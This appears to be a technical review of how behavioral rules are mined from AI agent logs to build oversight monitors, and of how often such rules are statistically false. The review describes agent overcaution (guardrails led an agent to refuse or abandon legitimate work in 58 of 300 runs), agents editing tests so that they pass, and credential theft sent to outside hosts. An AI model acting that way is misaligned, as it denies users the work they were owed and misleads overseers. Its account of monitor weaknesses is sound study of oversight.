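# False discoveries among behavioral rules extracted from agent trajectories for oversight

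## What is a behavioral rule extracted from agent trajectories?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. The model reads files, runs commands, opens web pages and uses the results to choose its next step. Agent software usually records the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. The record of one task is called a trajectory, or run. A behavioral rule is a checkable statement about runs, such as "if the agent edits a configuration file, it runs the tests" or "the agent never commits code before it has run the tests".

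People can write such rules by hand, or a program can extract them by searching past runs for regularities and keeping the ones that hold often enough. A second program, called a monitor, then checks new runs against the rules and raises an alert when a run does not fit. The search is the weak point, because a program that tries thousands of statements on the same runs will find some that hold there by luck. If it accepts one of them, that rule is a false discovery, which means its regularity does not hold in the population of all runs the agent would produce under the same conditions. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017) warn in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* that naive methods of pattern search can produce mostly spurious patterns.

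### From a log to a monitor

Behavioral rules are extracted from agent logs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes these logs as semi-structured records written by small pieces of added code while the agent works. Some fields have a fixed format (the type of step, the model's identifier, which step started which), and the rest is free text, such as the user's question and the model's replies. For coding agents, *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) divides a run by the user's instructions. Under each instruction it places a sequence of triples, each containing the model's message, the action it took (a shell command, a file edit, a search) and the result. It also keeps file paths, exit codes and changes to the code repository.

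Some overseers have much less data. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, recorded at a gateway between the agent and its tools, because prompts and internal reasoning are often confidential. Wang and colleagues found that logging systems commonly keep inputs and outputs but less consistently keep the agent's reasoning or permissions, so a rule like "the agent deletes files only with permission" may be impossible to check. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replayed recorded attacks from existing security benchmarks, similarly concludes that a formal monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

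The next step is to turn text into events. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) reduces each step of a run to its tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. Predicates are yes/no questions about an event or a state. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses libraries of 16 to 24 predicates per domain, such as whether a command destroys files or whether a robot comes near a hazard like a stove. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's whole situation at each moment as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per predicate. For the simplest kind of search, each run becomes a row of yes/no values in a table.

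Someone has to decide what counts as a yes in each column. For "the agent runs the tests", they must decide whether it counts if the agent ran one test file out of forty, or if the test command crashed on startup. Every rule that uses the column depends on these decisions. Wang, Sun and colleagues caution that records in a uniform format do not necessarily mean the same thing.

Candidate rules then come from templates, which are sentences with blanks, such as "if __ occurs, __ occurs". This practice is well established in process mining, the study of business workflows through their event logs. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) describes how a program fills the blanks with every combination of events in the log. The number of candidates grows quickly. With 24 predicates, the template above yields 24 × 23 = 552 candidates. Allowing two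 conditions on the left adds another 276 × 22 = 6,072.

The program scores each candidate rule on the runs, accepts those that pass a threshold and loads them into the monitor. A monitor can review finished runs or intervene in live ones. Elkoussy and Perez's monitor does both, and in live runs it checks each tool call before the call executes. The ProbGuard monitor estimates the chance that a run will stay safe and raises an alert when that chance drops below a set level.

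### The main forms of rule

Most candidate rules have one of a few shapes. The examples here are for a coding agent.

| Form | Pattern | Example | When a breach shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | If A occurs, B occurs | If the agent edits a configuration file, it runs the tests | At the end of the run |
| Ordering (precedence) | B never occurs before A | The agent never commits code before it has run the tests | As soon as B comes too early |
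| Ordering (response) | Whenever A occurs, B follows | Whenever a build fails, the agent opens the build log | At the end of the run |
| Absence | A never occurs | The agent never edits files outside the project folder | As soon as A occurs |
| Value bound | A quantity stays within limits | A run contains at most 60 tool calls | As soon as the count passes 60 |

An association does not specify order. It can also hold in both directions. For example, *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) lists a "co-existence" template for business processes, under which if either of two activities occurs in a case, the other must occur too.

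The ordering and absence forms are older than language models. *The Patterns*, a catalogue of templates for specifying software behavior, sorts its entries into those about whether something occurs and those about relative order. Two of the ordering forms, precedence and response, are easy to confuse. The catalogue's entry *Precedence Property Pattern* says that precedence means "some cause precedes each effect", while response means "some effect follows each cause". An agent that runs the tests and then stops without committing has kept the precedence rule "no commit before tests" but broken the response rule "after tests, a commit follows". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) gives everyday-language examples of absence, "an owl never appears", and of response, where a blue item must eventually appear whenever a triangle does.

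The last column of the table matters for stopping an agent mid-run. An agent cannot violate a response rule while the run is still going, because the required event may still occur, so Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run ends.

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that runs a program, observes the values it computes and reports properties that were true in the observed executions, for instance that a variable always lay between two numbers. A rule can also bound time. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

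### Three rules from an invented data set

Suppose that a company has collected 1,000 runs of a coding agent. The data set is invented, and its counts describe no real system. A search turns up three candidate rules, all of them associations:

- **Rule 1.** The agent edits a configuration file (200 runs), so it runs the tests (900 runs). Both occur in 170 runs.
- **Rule 2.** The agent reads a credentials file, which holds passwords or access keys (10 runs), so it opens an outbound connection to another computer (50 runs). Both occur in 5 runs.
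- **Rule 3.** The agent uses a certain rare command (1 run), so it opens an outbound connection (the same 50 runs). Both occur in that 1 run.

A two-by-two table sorts all 1,000 runs by the two sides of Rule 1.

| | Runs the tests | Does not run the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a configuration file | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Does not edit one | 730 | 70 | 800 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

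The support of a rule is the share of runs in which both sides occur. For Rule 1 it is 170 out of 1,000, or 17%. Its confidence is the share of runs with the condition that also have the consequence, here 170 out of 200, or 85%. Rule 2 has a support of 0.5% and a confidence of 50%. Rule 3 has a support of 0.1% and a confidence of 100%, the highest of the three, and it owes that figure to a single run. A threshold of 80% on confidence alone would accept Rules 1 and 3 and throw out Rule 2, the one that a security team would probably most like to know about. (Lift and leverage, two other common scores, also take into account how often the consequence occurs overall.)

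Comparing figures across fields requires checking the definitions first. Hämäläinen and Webb call confidence "precision", and *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* notes that process mining has two definitions each of support and confidence.

Neither score shows whether a regularity would recur in the next 1,000 runs. To judge that, an analyst needs a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the regularity did not exist. For Rule 1, a simple null model is that the agent runs the tests equally often whether or not it has edited a configuration file. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce such a result. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the rule is false.

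The power of a test is the probability that it accepts a real regularity. Hämäläinen and Webb point out that, for a given amount of data, making a test stricter to lower the risk of accepting a spurious pattern also lowers its power. Power drops most for rare events such as the ten credentials reads, because there is so little data about them.

A search also runs many tests at once. Hämäläinen and Webb calculate that if a search tests 10,000 spurious patterns and accepts every one with a p-value up to 0.05, it will accept up to 500 of them on average. Two quantities describe the error of the search as a whole. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the search accepts at least one false rule. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false rules among those it accepts, counted as zero when it accepts none. If a search accepts 40 rules and 4 of them are false,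 the false share in that search is 10%. The FDR is the average of such shares over many searches on fresh data. Under the FWER, this search counts as a failure, as it would if only one of the 40 rules were false.

### False discoveries, false alarms and habits

A false discovery is an error about a rule. Suppose the rare command in Rule 3 has nothing to do with the network, and the agent just happened to download a package in the same run. Over a much longer period, the command appears in 20 more runs, and the agent opens no outbound connection in 19 of them. Rule 3 was then a false discovery from the day the search accepted it, even if no monitor ever used it.

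A false alarm is an error about a run, an alert when nothing in the run was wrong. If a monitor had enforced Rule 3 over that longer period, it would have raised 19 alerts, all of them false alarms if those runs were otherwise in order. Rules with no statistical error can also produce false alarms. Even if the 85% confidence of Rule 1 is accurate for the agent in general, a monitor that enforces the rule will raise an alert on about 30 of every 200 runs with a configuration edit. If the agent only corrected a comment in 25 of those 30 runs, those 25 alerts are false alarms.

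A rule can describe a real regularity that nobody requires the agent to follow. For example, an agent might list the contents of the project folder at the start of 99% of its runs. More data would confirm the habit, but the agent does nothing wrong if it skips this step. The same problem occurs in software engineering. Le Goues and Weimer, in *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining*, give the example of programs that check whether a list has another item and then fetch it. The two calls often occur together, but a program may legitimately check and never fetch. Gabel and Su, in *Testing Mined Specifications*, count a rule as true only if it is necessary for correctness. They alter a program so that it breaks the rule, then run its tests. If the altered program still works, they discard the rule.

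"False positive" can therefore mean two things. Le Goues and Weimer use it for any candidate rule that does not describe required behavior, so their false-positive rates include both genuine habits and flukes. Those rates come from software, and even for software they are not false discovery rates in the statistical sense.

*Specification Mining*, a research project's page, describes inferring the rules for using a programming interface from running programs. The project assumes that "Common behavior is correct behavior", though an expert still examines the output. This assumption seems riskier for agents, which can repeat a bad habit in every run. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) separates descriptions of how a system is from norms that every change to it must follow. Some rules start out as norms. For example, the AgentPex tool in *Willful Disobedience*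 (2026) takes its rules from the agent's written instructions and is told to leave out anything they do not directly state. A rule mined from runs only describes what agents did until a person confirms that they should do it.

That person also has to decide whether the monitor should raise an alert when the agent breaks the rule or when it follows it. Enforced literally, Rule 2 would trigger an alert when the agent reads credentials and then does *not* contact another computer, which is the harmless case. A security team would want an alert when the agent does both. The source of the runs can help with this decision. Liu and colleagues learn from normal runs, so a departure from the pattern is suspicious, whereas Dai and Wang learn from failures and try to prevent the pattern from recurring.

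### Why overseers want mined rules

People write most rules by hand, which may seem simpler than extracting them when so much is left for people to decide anyway. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that the defences shipped with tool-using agents are in practice mostly rule-based. But Liu and colleagues complain that comprehensive rule sets take extensive manual work and still leave gaps.

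The rules also go out of date. Ma and colleagues point out that they are static while developers update the model, add tools and revise prompts. A rule set that suited the agent at launch starts raising false alarms on ordinary work or missing new hazards, and experts cannot revise it as fast as the agent changes. Dai and Wang make the same criticism of guardrails for coding agents.

Hand-written rules also miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and more staff would not necessarily fix this. Many dangers lie in combinations of actions. Reading credentials is benign and calling an outside service is routine, as Ma and colleagues observe, but one after the other may be data theft. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) likewise reports that rule checks at single points in a run can miss failures that become evident only after several tool calls. A search through every pair of predicates will include credentials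 and outbound connections even if nobody thought to check them, but it will also include hundreds of unrelated pairs.

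## How do current systems extract rules, and what must a rule pass to be accepted?

Because so many of the candidates are unrelated pairs, the test that decides which rules reach the monitor matters a lot. Five systems from 2025 and 2026 learn from different runs and get their rules from a counting procedure, a logic solver or a language model. None of their main acceptance steps measures how easily chance alone could have produced an individual rule's record, and none becomes stricter when the search tries more candidates.

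### Learning from ordinary runs

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis, which learns from normal runs, on two agents. One directs patients to hospital departments, and the other files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each agent.

The program first gives each tool a level based on how early it is called in the normal runs. Tools that occur in either order share a level. The program then cuts each run into short units, each of which passes through the levels once. For example, a run that looks up orthopedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one per department. A new run fails the structural check if it contains a unit that never occurred in the runs used for learning.

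A language model then adds conditions. It reads each unit and notes what led to the action, for instance that a knee complaint led to orthopedics. It merges all notes that share a sequence of tools into one general rule. For this step, Liu and colleagues prompt the model to keep "conditions appearing in most instances" and remove outliers, and they apply no other acceptance test. They don't define "most" numerically, and the merge works the same way whether a sequence comes from two runs or two hundred.

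They also state that new data "cannot invalidate previously discovered relationships" in their model of tool relations, but their algorithm does not seem to have this property. If it did, a fluke would stay in the model forever. For example, if the only run so far calls tools A, B and C in that order, C sits one level below B. A second run with the order A, C, B moves C up to B's level, and the relation between them disappears. In practice, an ordering rule survives only as long as no normal run contradicts it, which amounts to requiring 100% confidence.

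With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 on the clinic agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, here the share of alerts that were right, and recall, the share of abnormal runs that the monitor caught.) The same language model scored 0.850 and 0.842 when it judged runs without the learned rules. Liu and colleagues do not report how they split the data, but the clinic figures are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs with about ten false alarms, which would leave 1,000 normal runs for learning. Removing the learned conditions lowered the clinic score to 0.908, so the conditions help as a group, but the paper does not report which individual conditions help.

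In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) use both successful and failed runs and no language model. They reduce each step to an activity label, such as "search" or "edit", and draw a map with one state per label. An arrow runs from one label to another if the second ever came directly after the first. To be accepted, an arrow must occur at least twice across all the runs or be the only way out of its state. On twelve public datasets, with 80% of the runs used for learning and 20% for testing, the maps had 7 to 43 states and could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in held-out runs, averaged over runs. On the eight datasets of real runs with outcome labels, they also rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled sequences.

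An arrow can hardly be a false discovery. If an edit came directly after a search twice, then an edit can come after a search. The claim that may be false is the unspoken one, that nothing else comes after a search. Cho and colleagues have a guarantee for it. If the complete map has r arrows, and each appears in at least a share p of independent runs, the program will have seen all of them with probability 1 − δ after

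N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

runs. For SWE-agent, a coding agent whose map has 51 arrows, p = 1% and δ = 5% give about 693 runs. The formula covers the arrows that the program sees, before it drops those that it saw only once. It also gives no assurance about steps that occur in fewer than 1% of runs. A monitor that treated every missing arrow as a violation would raise false alarms on exactly those rare but legitimate steps.

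Cho and colleagues also built a monitor from two threshold rules, one on how much a run loops and one on how many distinct states it has visited. On SWE-agent, where 84.3% of the runs fail, the monitor had a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%, and it raised its alert after 32% of the run on average. Flagging every run would give a precision of 84.3% and a slightly better F1 score, 0.914 against 0.904. These percentages imply that the two rules flag about 94% of all runs and about 84% of the successful ones.

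The researchers note the effect of the failure rate and use AUROC, which it does not inflate. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen passing run, so random guessing gives 0.5. A quarter of the way through SWE-agent runs, features from the map reach an AUROC of 0.66. On finished runs, the best result is 0.94, for a customer-service agent in telecommunications.

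### Learning from failures

AgentGuard, which Dai and Wang published in September 2026, builds rules from documented failures of coding agents. It is a different tool from the 2025 runtime-verification system of the same name. The researchers started with 642 failures on 382 tasks. Each task has several steps in a code repository and one planted trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. They used 461 failures from 282 tasks to build rules and kept the other 100 tasks for testing.

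Each failure yields one finding, which yields one candidate rule. A candidate rule specifies the situation, the forbidden action, any exception, a safe alternative and the stage of work at which it applies. In Dai and Wang's example, a test has exposed a bug and the task is to fix the source code. The agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the task asks for a corrected test. It should fix the code and run the test again.

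The program then merges candidates. Two rules count as duplicates if they forbid the same action at the same stage, under compatible conditions, and prescribe the same response. A general rule absorbs a specific one only if it covers the same cases without restricting any more legitimate behavior. Rules that prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action stay separate or receive narrower conditions. This reduced 461 candidates to 15 guardrails, an average of about 31 candidates per guardrail. The number may vary widely between guardrails. Dai and Wang do not report it for each one, and the procedure allows a single failure to produce a guardrail.

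To stay in the set, a rule must be grounded in the evidence of a run, observable before the action, actionable, and "non-interfering" with legitimate work. Dai and Wang give no procedure for checking these criteria. A careful reader could judge the first three from the rule and its source run. Judging the fourth requires runs in which nothing went wrong, but the construction set contains only failures, so it can't show whether agents also take the forbidden action in most good runs, for good reasons.

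The test on the 100 held-out tasks suggests that something did interfere. Dai and Wang ran Claude Code, a coding agent, with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 on every task three times with the guardrails and three times without. With the guardrails, the share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the 300 guarded runs and in none of the unguarded ones.

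These effects are large, and Dai and Wang tested them properly, with confidence intervals and randomization tests that treat each task as a unit. But they tested the 15 guardrails together. Finding a harmful guardrail would require removing one at a time and repeating the runs. Dai and Wang only counted adverse effects by group of guardrails, and the groups on reporting and on understanding the project had the most. Every task also contained a trap, so the experiment did not measure how often the guardrails would obstruct ordinary work.

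### Learning from labels and mistakes

AutoSpec starts from rules that experts wrote and revises them using both safe and unsafe runs. Ma and colleagues collected 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots, and people labelled each run as safe or unsafe. The program broadens the rules to catch unsafe runs they miss and tightens them to avoid flagging safe runs.

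The edits come from inductive logic programming, a way of learning logical rules from examples. A solver searches for the smallest combination of predicates that holds in every missed unsafe run and in none of the wrongly flagged safe ones. The program turns that combination into candidate edits, which add or drop a condition, add an exception, or add another rule.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with 10 unsafe and 15 safe runs and a rule that flags every network call. The rule wrongly flags nine scripts that only run a package manager, so the program adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses one script that steals credentials, so the program adds a branch for code that reads credentials and contacts an outside host. The new branch makes sense from a security standpoint, but only one run supports it.

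The program scores each candidate rule set on the same labelled runs that prompted the edit, and keeps the best one if it beats the current set. It compares sets by F1 and breaks ties by precision, the number of unresolved mistakes and the number of rules. The search tried 319 candidates for the code agents and 600 for the robots. Because it accepts only improvements, the score on these runs cannot fall, so a rising score is weak evidence that an edit will help on new runs. For example, Ma and colleagues report that a version of AutoSpec without the logic solver scored 0.480 on held-out code runs, below the 0.698 of the expert rules it started from. They attribute the drop to over-specialization.

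Ma and colleagues report F1 scores for AutoSpec of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots. They present these as held-out results, but their figures are inconsistent with that. The precision and recall for robots imply that the test included 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe robot run in the dataset. For code, AutoSpec's figures imply 48 unsafe runs and its competitors' figures imply 38, so they cannot all have been tested on the same set. Both F1 scores also match, to three decimals, the scores reported on the data used for refinement.

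Ma and colleagues also ran a separate, more trustworthy experiment, in which they learned rules on a random 70% of the runs and tested them on the other 30%. The scores were 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. Precision for robots was 0.800, so one alert in five was false, on a test of about 30 runs. The code score may still overstate how well the method works, because the safe code runs came from a language model prompted for harmless operations that "avoid triggering security predicates". The rules consist of such predicates, and ordinary work may trigger them more often.

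*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mines rules to explain when an action that looks dangerous is harmless. It trains a language model to watch an agent and decide at each step whether to let it continue, ask a question or stop it. Training uses 3,184 runs with about 22,000 annotated steps. The mined rules serve as hints during training and do not run as separate checks afterwards.

Whenever the monitor in training intervenes on a safe step, the program logs the false alarm, the violation that the monitor claimed and the kind of action involved. Once a combination of claim and action has at least three logged false alarms from at least two runs, the monitor writes a candidate rule stating when the apparent violation is benign. Of the five systems, this one has the most explicit acceptance test. Gu and colleagues write it as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

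accept the rule if (false alarms cleared ÷ false alarms tested) ≥ 1/2 and violations cleared = 0

The program tests the rule on up to three of the logged false alarms, each from a different run, and on up to five known violations of the same kind, including the most similar one on record. The same language model judges whether the rule, applied literally, would clear each case. If the rule clears a violation, the model gets one chance to rewrite the rule with that violation in view, and the program tests the new version.

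The false-alarm part of the test is lenient. Three alarms from only two runs supply just two test cases, and a rule has to clear only half of them. It can therefore pass by clearing one false alarm, which is among the cases the model used to write the rule. The part about violations is better because it uses cases chosen to be hard for the rule. Some come from 512 pairs of runs that Gu and colleagues built for training, in which an unsafe run and a safe one are identical until the step where the unsafe run breaks the policy. Still, five cases are few, and mistakes here are serious because a false rule leads the monitor to miss a real violation.

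Once rules are accepted, the program gives retrieval priority to those that have since reduced false alarms. This uses new data, but it rewards rules only for suppressing alarms and does not penalize those that also suppress justified ones.

Gu and colleagues measure the finished monitor with Youden's J, which is recall plus the share of safe runs left alone, minus 1. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the smaller version of StepSafe scored 53.0 over five benchmarks with 4,033 runs, against 46.2 for the best earlier open-source monitor. The mined rules account for only a small part of this score. Adding them raised the share of safe runs left alone from 77.1% to 80.0%, while the share of unsafe runs caught too late or never rose from 20.4% to 21.3%.

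### The acceptance tests side by side

| System | Minimum count | Held-out test | Significance test | Correction for the number of candidates | Redundancy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues | Not reported; "most instances" | Whole system; split not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Merges rules with the same tool sequence |
| Arrows in the map, Cho and colleagues | 2 occurrences, unless the arrow is the only way out | Whole map, on 20% of runs | None in the construction | None in the construction | Counts repeated transitions as one arrow |
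| AgentGuard, Dai and Wang | Not reported | Whole set, on 100 tasks | Whole set only | Not reported | Merges duplicates; general rules absorb specific ones |
| AutoSpec, Ma and colleagues | Not reported; 1 run in the worked example | Whole set, on 30% of runs | Not reported for rules | Not reported | Prefers fewer rules when other scores tie |
| StepSafe, Gu and colleagues | 3 false alarms from 2 runs | Whole monitor, on five benchmarks | Whole monitor only | Not reported | Not reported; at most 64 rules |

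Every system has some test of the finished product, which may be the test that matters most to a company deciding whether to install it. Passing that test does not establish that the individual rules are true. A set of fifteen rules can perform well even if three are useless, and those three will start to matter when the agent changes or when an engineer reads the list to learn how the agent behaves.

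None of the redundancy checks formally tests whether one rule's association merely follows from another's. Those that compare the content of rules do so by wording, conditions or tool sequences.

The empty column for the number of candidates matters because a solver that tries many predicates can easily find one that fits by chance. For example, a solver might have to tell three missed unsafe runs from three wrongly flagged safe ones, using 24 predicates that are unrelated to safety and each hold in a random half of all runs. A given predicate has a 2 in 64 chance, or about 3%, of holding in all three runs of one group and none of the other. The chance that at least one of the 24 does so is about 53%, and it is higher if the solver may also combine predicates. In AutoSpec, an edit based on such a predicate would also have to raise the score on all the labelled runs, which removes some chance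 matches. But an exception that happens to fit three false alarms and loses no detections also raises that score.

### What can three passing runs show?

Some developers have far fewer runs than any of these systems. They may build a validation model, a description of acceptable behavior used to check later runs, from just two to ten passing runs. Suppose an agent ran the tests before committing in all three available runs. How often might it fail to do so in general?

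If the agent skips the tests in a share p of its runs, the probability that three independent runs contain no exception is (1 − p)³. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Three clean runs are thus compatible with an agent that breaks the rule 63% of the time. The bound falls slowly as runs accumulate.

| Runs without an exception | 95% upper bound on the exception rate |
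|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even these figures overstate how reliable a mined rule is. They apply to a rule chosen before looking at the runs, whereas a search picks rules because they had no exceptions. Suppose that an agent has 40 independent, optional habits and follows each in half of its runs. In three runs, it will on average follow five of them every time and another five never. A model built from those runs could contain five rules of the form "the agent always does this" and five of the form "the agent never does that", and all ten would be false.

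Defenders of learning from so few runs reply that structural analysis and semantic matching supply the missing evidence. The clinic agent that Liu and colleagues built gives this some support. One of its tools recommends departments but accepts only certain symptom keywords, and another tool lists those keywords, so the agent has a reason to fetch the list first. Someone who knows how the tools work could write that ordering rule after seeing one run, or none.

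Semantic matching recognizes that "chest pain" and "chest discomfort" are the same condition, so runs with different wording count towards the same rule. This pools the evidence but doesn't add any runs. Loose matching can also make a rule look more reliable than it is, because a loosely matched rule will rarely show an exception. In the prompt that Liu and colleagues use, two sets of conditions match if a single pair of items is similar, and an empty value matches anything.

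Neither kind of evidence helps much in judging a habit that the tools give no reason for. If the agent listed the project folder at the start of all three runs, structural analysis will find that step on every path to success, but this only repeats the observation that the step occurred in three out of three runs. Since all the runs passed, there is also no failed run to show whether skipping the step does any harm. To find out, a developer would need more runs, or would have to block the step and see whether the agent still completes the task, much as Gabel and Su did with software.

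## How often are extracted rules false?

Even with many runs, the number of rules a search accepts by chance depends largely on how many event types the log contains. The agent datasets that Cho and colleagues used have between 6 and 42 event types.

With 40 event types, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways to fill a template such as "if __ occurs, __ occurs", so eight such templates give 12,480 candidate rules. If none of them were real, a program that accepts every rule with a p-value up to 0.05 would accept about 624 on average. Allowing conditions with two or three events greatly increases the number of candidates, because there are 780 ways to choose two events out of 40 and 9,880 ways to choose three.

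| Events in the condition | Conditions × consequences | Candidates from eight templates | Accepted at 0.05 if none is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 × 39 = 1,560 | 12,480 | 624 |
| 2 | 780 × 38 = 29,640 | 237,120 | 11,856 |
| 3 | 9,880 × 37 = 365,560 | 2,924,480 | 146,224 |

A search can skip combinations that never occur in the runs, which removes many of the three-event conditions. But if a single-event rule is real, adding any one of 38 unrelated events to its condition produces another rule that looks about equally good. Webb argues in *Discovering significant rules* that in many applications a rule is interesting only if all its parts contribute to the correlation.

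A threshold of 0.05 lets through about 5% of the false candidates, but the share of accepted rules that are false can be much higher. If 200 of the 12,480 candidates are real and the test has a power of 80%, the program accepts 160 real rules and about 614 false ones, so 79% of its output is false. If 2,000 are real, the same test accepts 1,600 real rules and 524 false ones, so 25% is false. Nobody knows the number of real rules in advance, so the false share cannot be calculated from the threshold alone.

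A search that keeps only the best-looking rules has still tested every candidate. Megiddo and Srikant, in *System and method for discovering predictive association rules*, a patent filed in 1998, compare two programs that each start from 5,000 pairs and keep 1,000. The program that picks its 1,000 at random and then tests them has tested 1,000 hypotheses, while the one that picks the 1,000 with the smallest p-values has tested all 5,000. Megiddo and Srikant also note that the smallest of k p-values averages 1/(k + 1) when no association is real. For 12,480 candidates that is about 0.00008, which would look very convincing to someone who saw only the winning rule.

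### Ways to measure the false share

Researchers can generate artificial runs with known rules planted in them to measure what share of the extracted rules is false. Any accepted rule that does not follow from the planted ones is false, and the share of planted rules that the search finds is its power. The result applies to real agents only to the extent that the artificial runs resemble real ones.

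Megiddo and Srikant randomized real data instead. Their program creates artificial shopping baskets in which each item is about as common as in the real data but independent of every other item, then runs the same search on them. Any rule it finds there is due to chance, so the number of these rules gives an estimate of how many false rules to expect in the real output, though not which ones they are. The estimate can be too low if the randomization destroys some structure in the real data. For example, long agent runs contain more events of every kind, so unrelated events occur together in them.

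Testing a rule on held-out runs helps reveal flukes, since a chance pattern seldom repeats. It does not reveal errors that both sets of runs share, such as a pattern that comes from using the same 50 tasks in both. Rules about rare conditions are also hard to retest. If a condition occurs in one run out of 200 on average, a set of 200 held-out runs has a 37% chance of containing no case of it.

Experts can judge whether a rule makes sense and whether the agent has to follow it. But inspection is slow, and a knowledgeable person can often think of a reason for a coincidence. Reviewers also disagree, so careful studies report their agreement, often as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

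### Daikon and Oca

The most recent direct comparison, *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026), comes from software and relies on expert inspection. It tested two tools that infer invariants, which are properties that should hold whenever a program reaches a given point. Daikon, the older tool, which Ernst helped create, fills a fixed set of templates with the program's variables and drops any candidate that the observed executions contradict. Oca, which the paper introduces, has a language model read the source code and propose up to five invariants for each entry to and exit from a method (a named block of code). It then runs the project's own tests and reports every proposal that the tests checked at least once and never contradicted.

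The researchers sampled 50 reported invariants from each tool. The 100 invariants came from 19 methods in six large open-source Java projects. They spread the sample across projects and across methods that the tests exercised with different numbers of inputs. One author removed every sign of which tool had produced each invariant and rewrote Daikon's in Java to look like Oca's. Two other authors then independently judged each invariant against the source code. They agreed on 89 of the 100 (kappa 0.78), and a third author settled the rest.

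An invariant counted as false if it did not follow from the program's semantics and the programmer's expressed intent, and had survived only because no available execution contradicted it. Of Daikon's 50 invariants, 38 were false (76%), compared with 9 of Oca's 50 (18%). If each set is treated as a simple random sample, the 95% intervals are roughly 63–86% for Daikon and 10–31% for Oca. The uncertainty is probably larger because the invariants come from only 19 methods.

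False invariants survive when the tests never produce a counterexample. If every test calls a method with a list of fewer than ten items, the invariant "the list has fewer than ten items" will hold in all of them. A significance test does little to catch such invariants, because it assumes that future executions will resemble the observed ones. Daikon already uses statistical tests to suppress coincidences, while Oca has none. Extra tests written to find counterexamples help somewhat. According to Arvan and colleagues, Balestra and colleagues eliminated up to 12% of another tool's invalid assertions by having a language model write such tests.

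Agent runs have the same weakness. Cho and colleagues point out that observed runs are all positive examples, which alone cannot in general identify everything an agent can do. A mined rule such as "a run opens at most 12 files" may hold only because nobody has yet given the agent a large task.

The gap between the tools is consistent with the number of invariants each reported. Across the six projects, Daikon reported 498,100 and Oca reported 20,518, so Daikon's templates had far more opportunities to produce a coincidence. But Oca's language model also reads the code, which could also explain the gap, and the study does not separate the two effects. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to Daikon because, on three of the projects, it could not process a full recording and worked from a sample of the executions. The skipped executions may have contained counterexamples to its false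 invariants.

The 76% is also not an estimate for all of Daikon's output, because the Hudi project supplied 63% of Daikon's invariants but a different share of the sample. The reviewers applied a stricter standard than the definition of a false discovery, under which a rule is false only if it fails in the population the data came from. They would count an invariant as false if it failed only on inputs no user ever supplies, even though it holds in that population.

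### Earlier results from specification mining

Older studies of software report even higher shares of false rules. In *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (2009), Le Goues and Weimer looked for rules of the form "a call to A must be followed by a call to B" in seven Java programs with 866,000 lines of code. Their tool used the source code to list up to 20 possible paths through each method, without recording any runs. Le Goues and Weimer checked the resulting rules by hand and compared them with published results for two earlier rule miners, ECC and WN.

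| Miner | Valid rules | False rules | False share | Violations found with the valid rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | 13 | 2,508 | 99.5% | 50 |
| WN | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| Le Goues and Weimer, balanced | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| Le Goues and Weimer, precise | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

The share of false rules for the same seven programs ranged from 5% to 99.5%, depending on how the miner decided which rules to accept. ECC considers any pair of calls that share data if the second sometimes, but not always, follows the first. It then ranks the pairs for a person to read from the top. The 99.5% figure covers the entire list, and the share of false rules may well be lower near the top.

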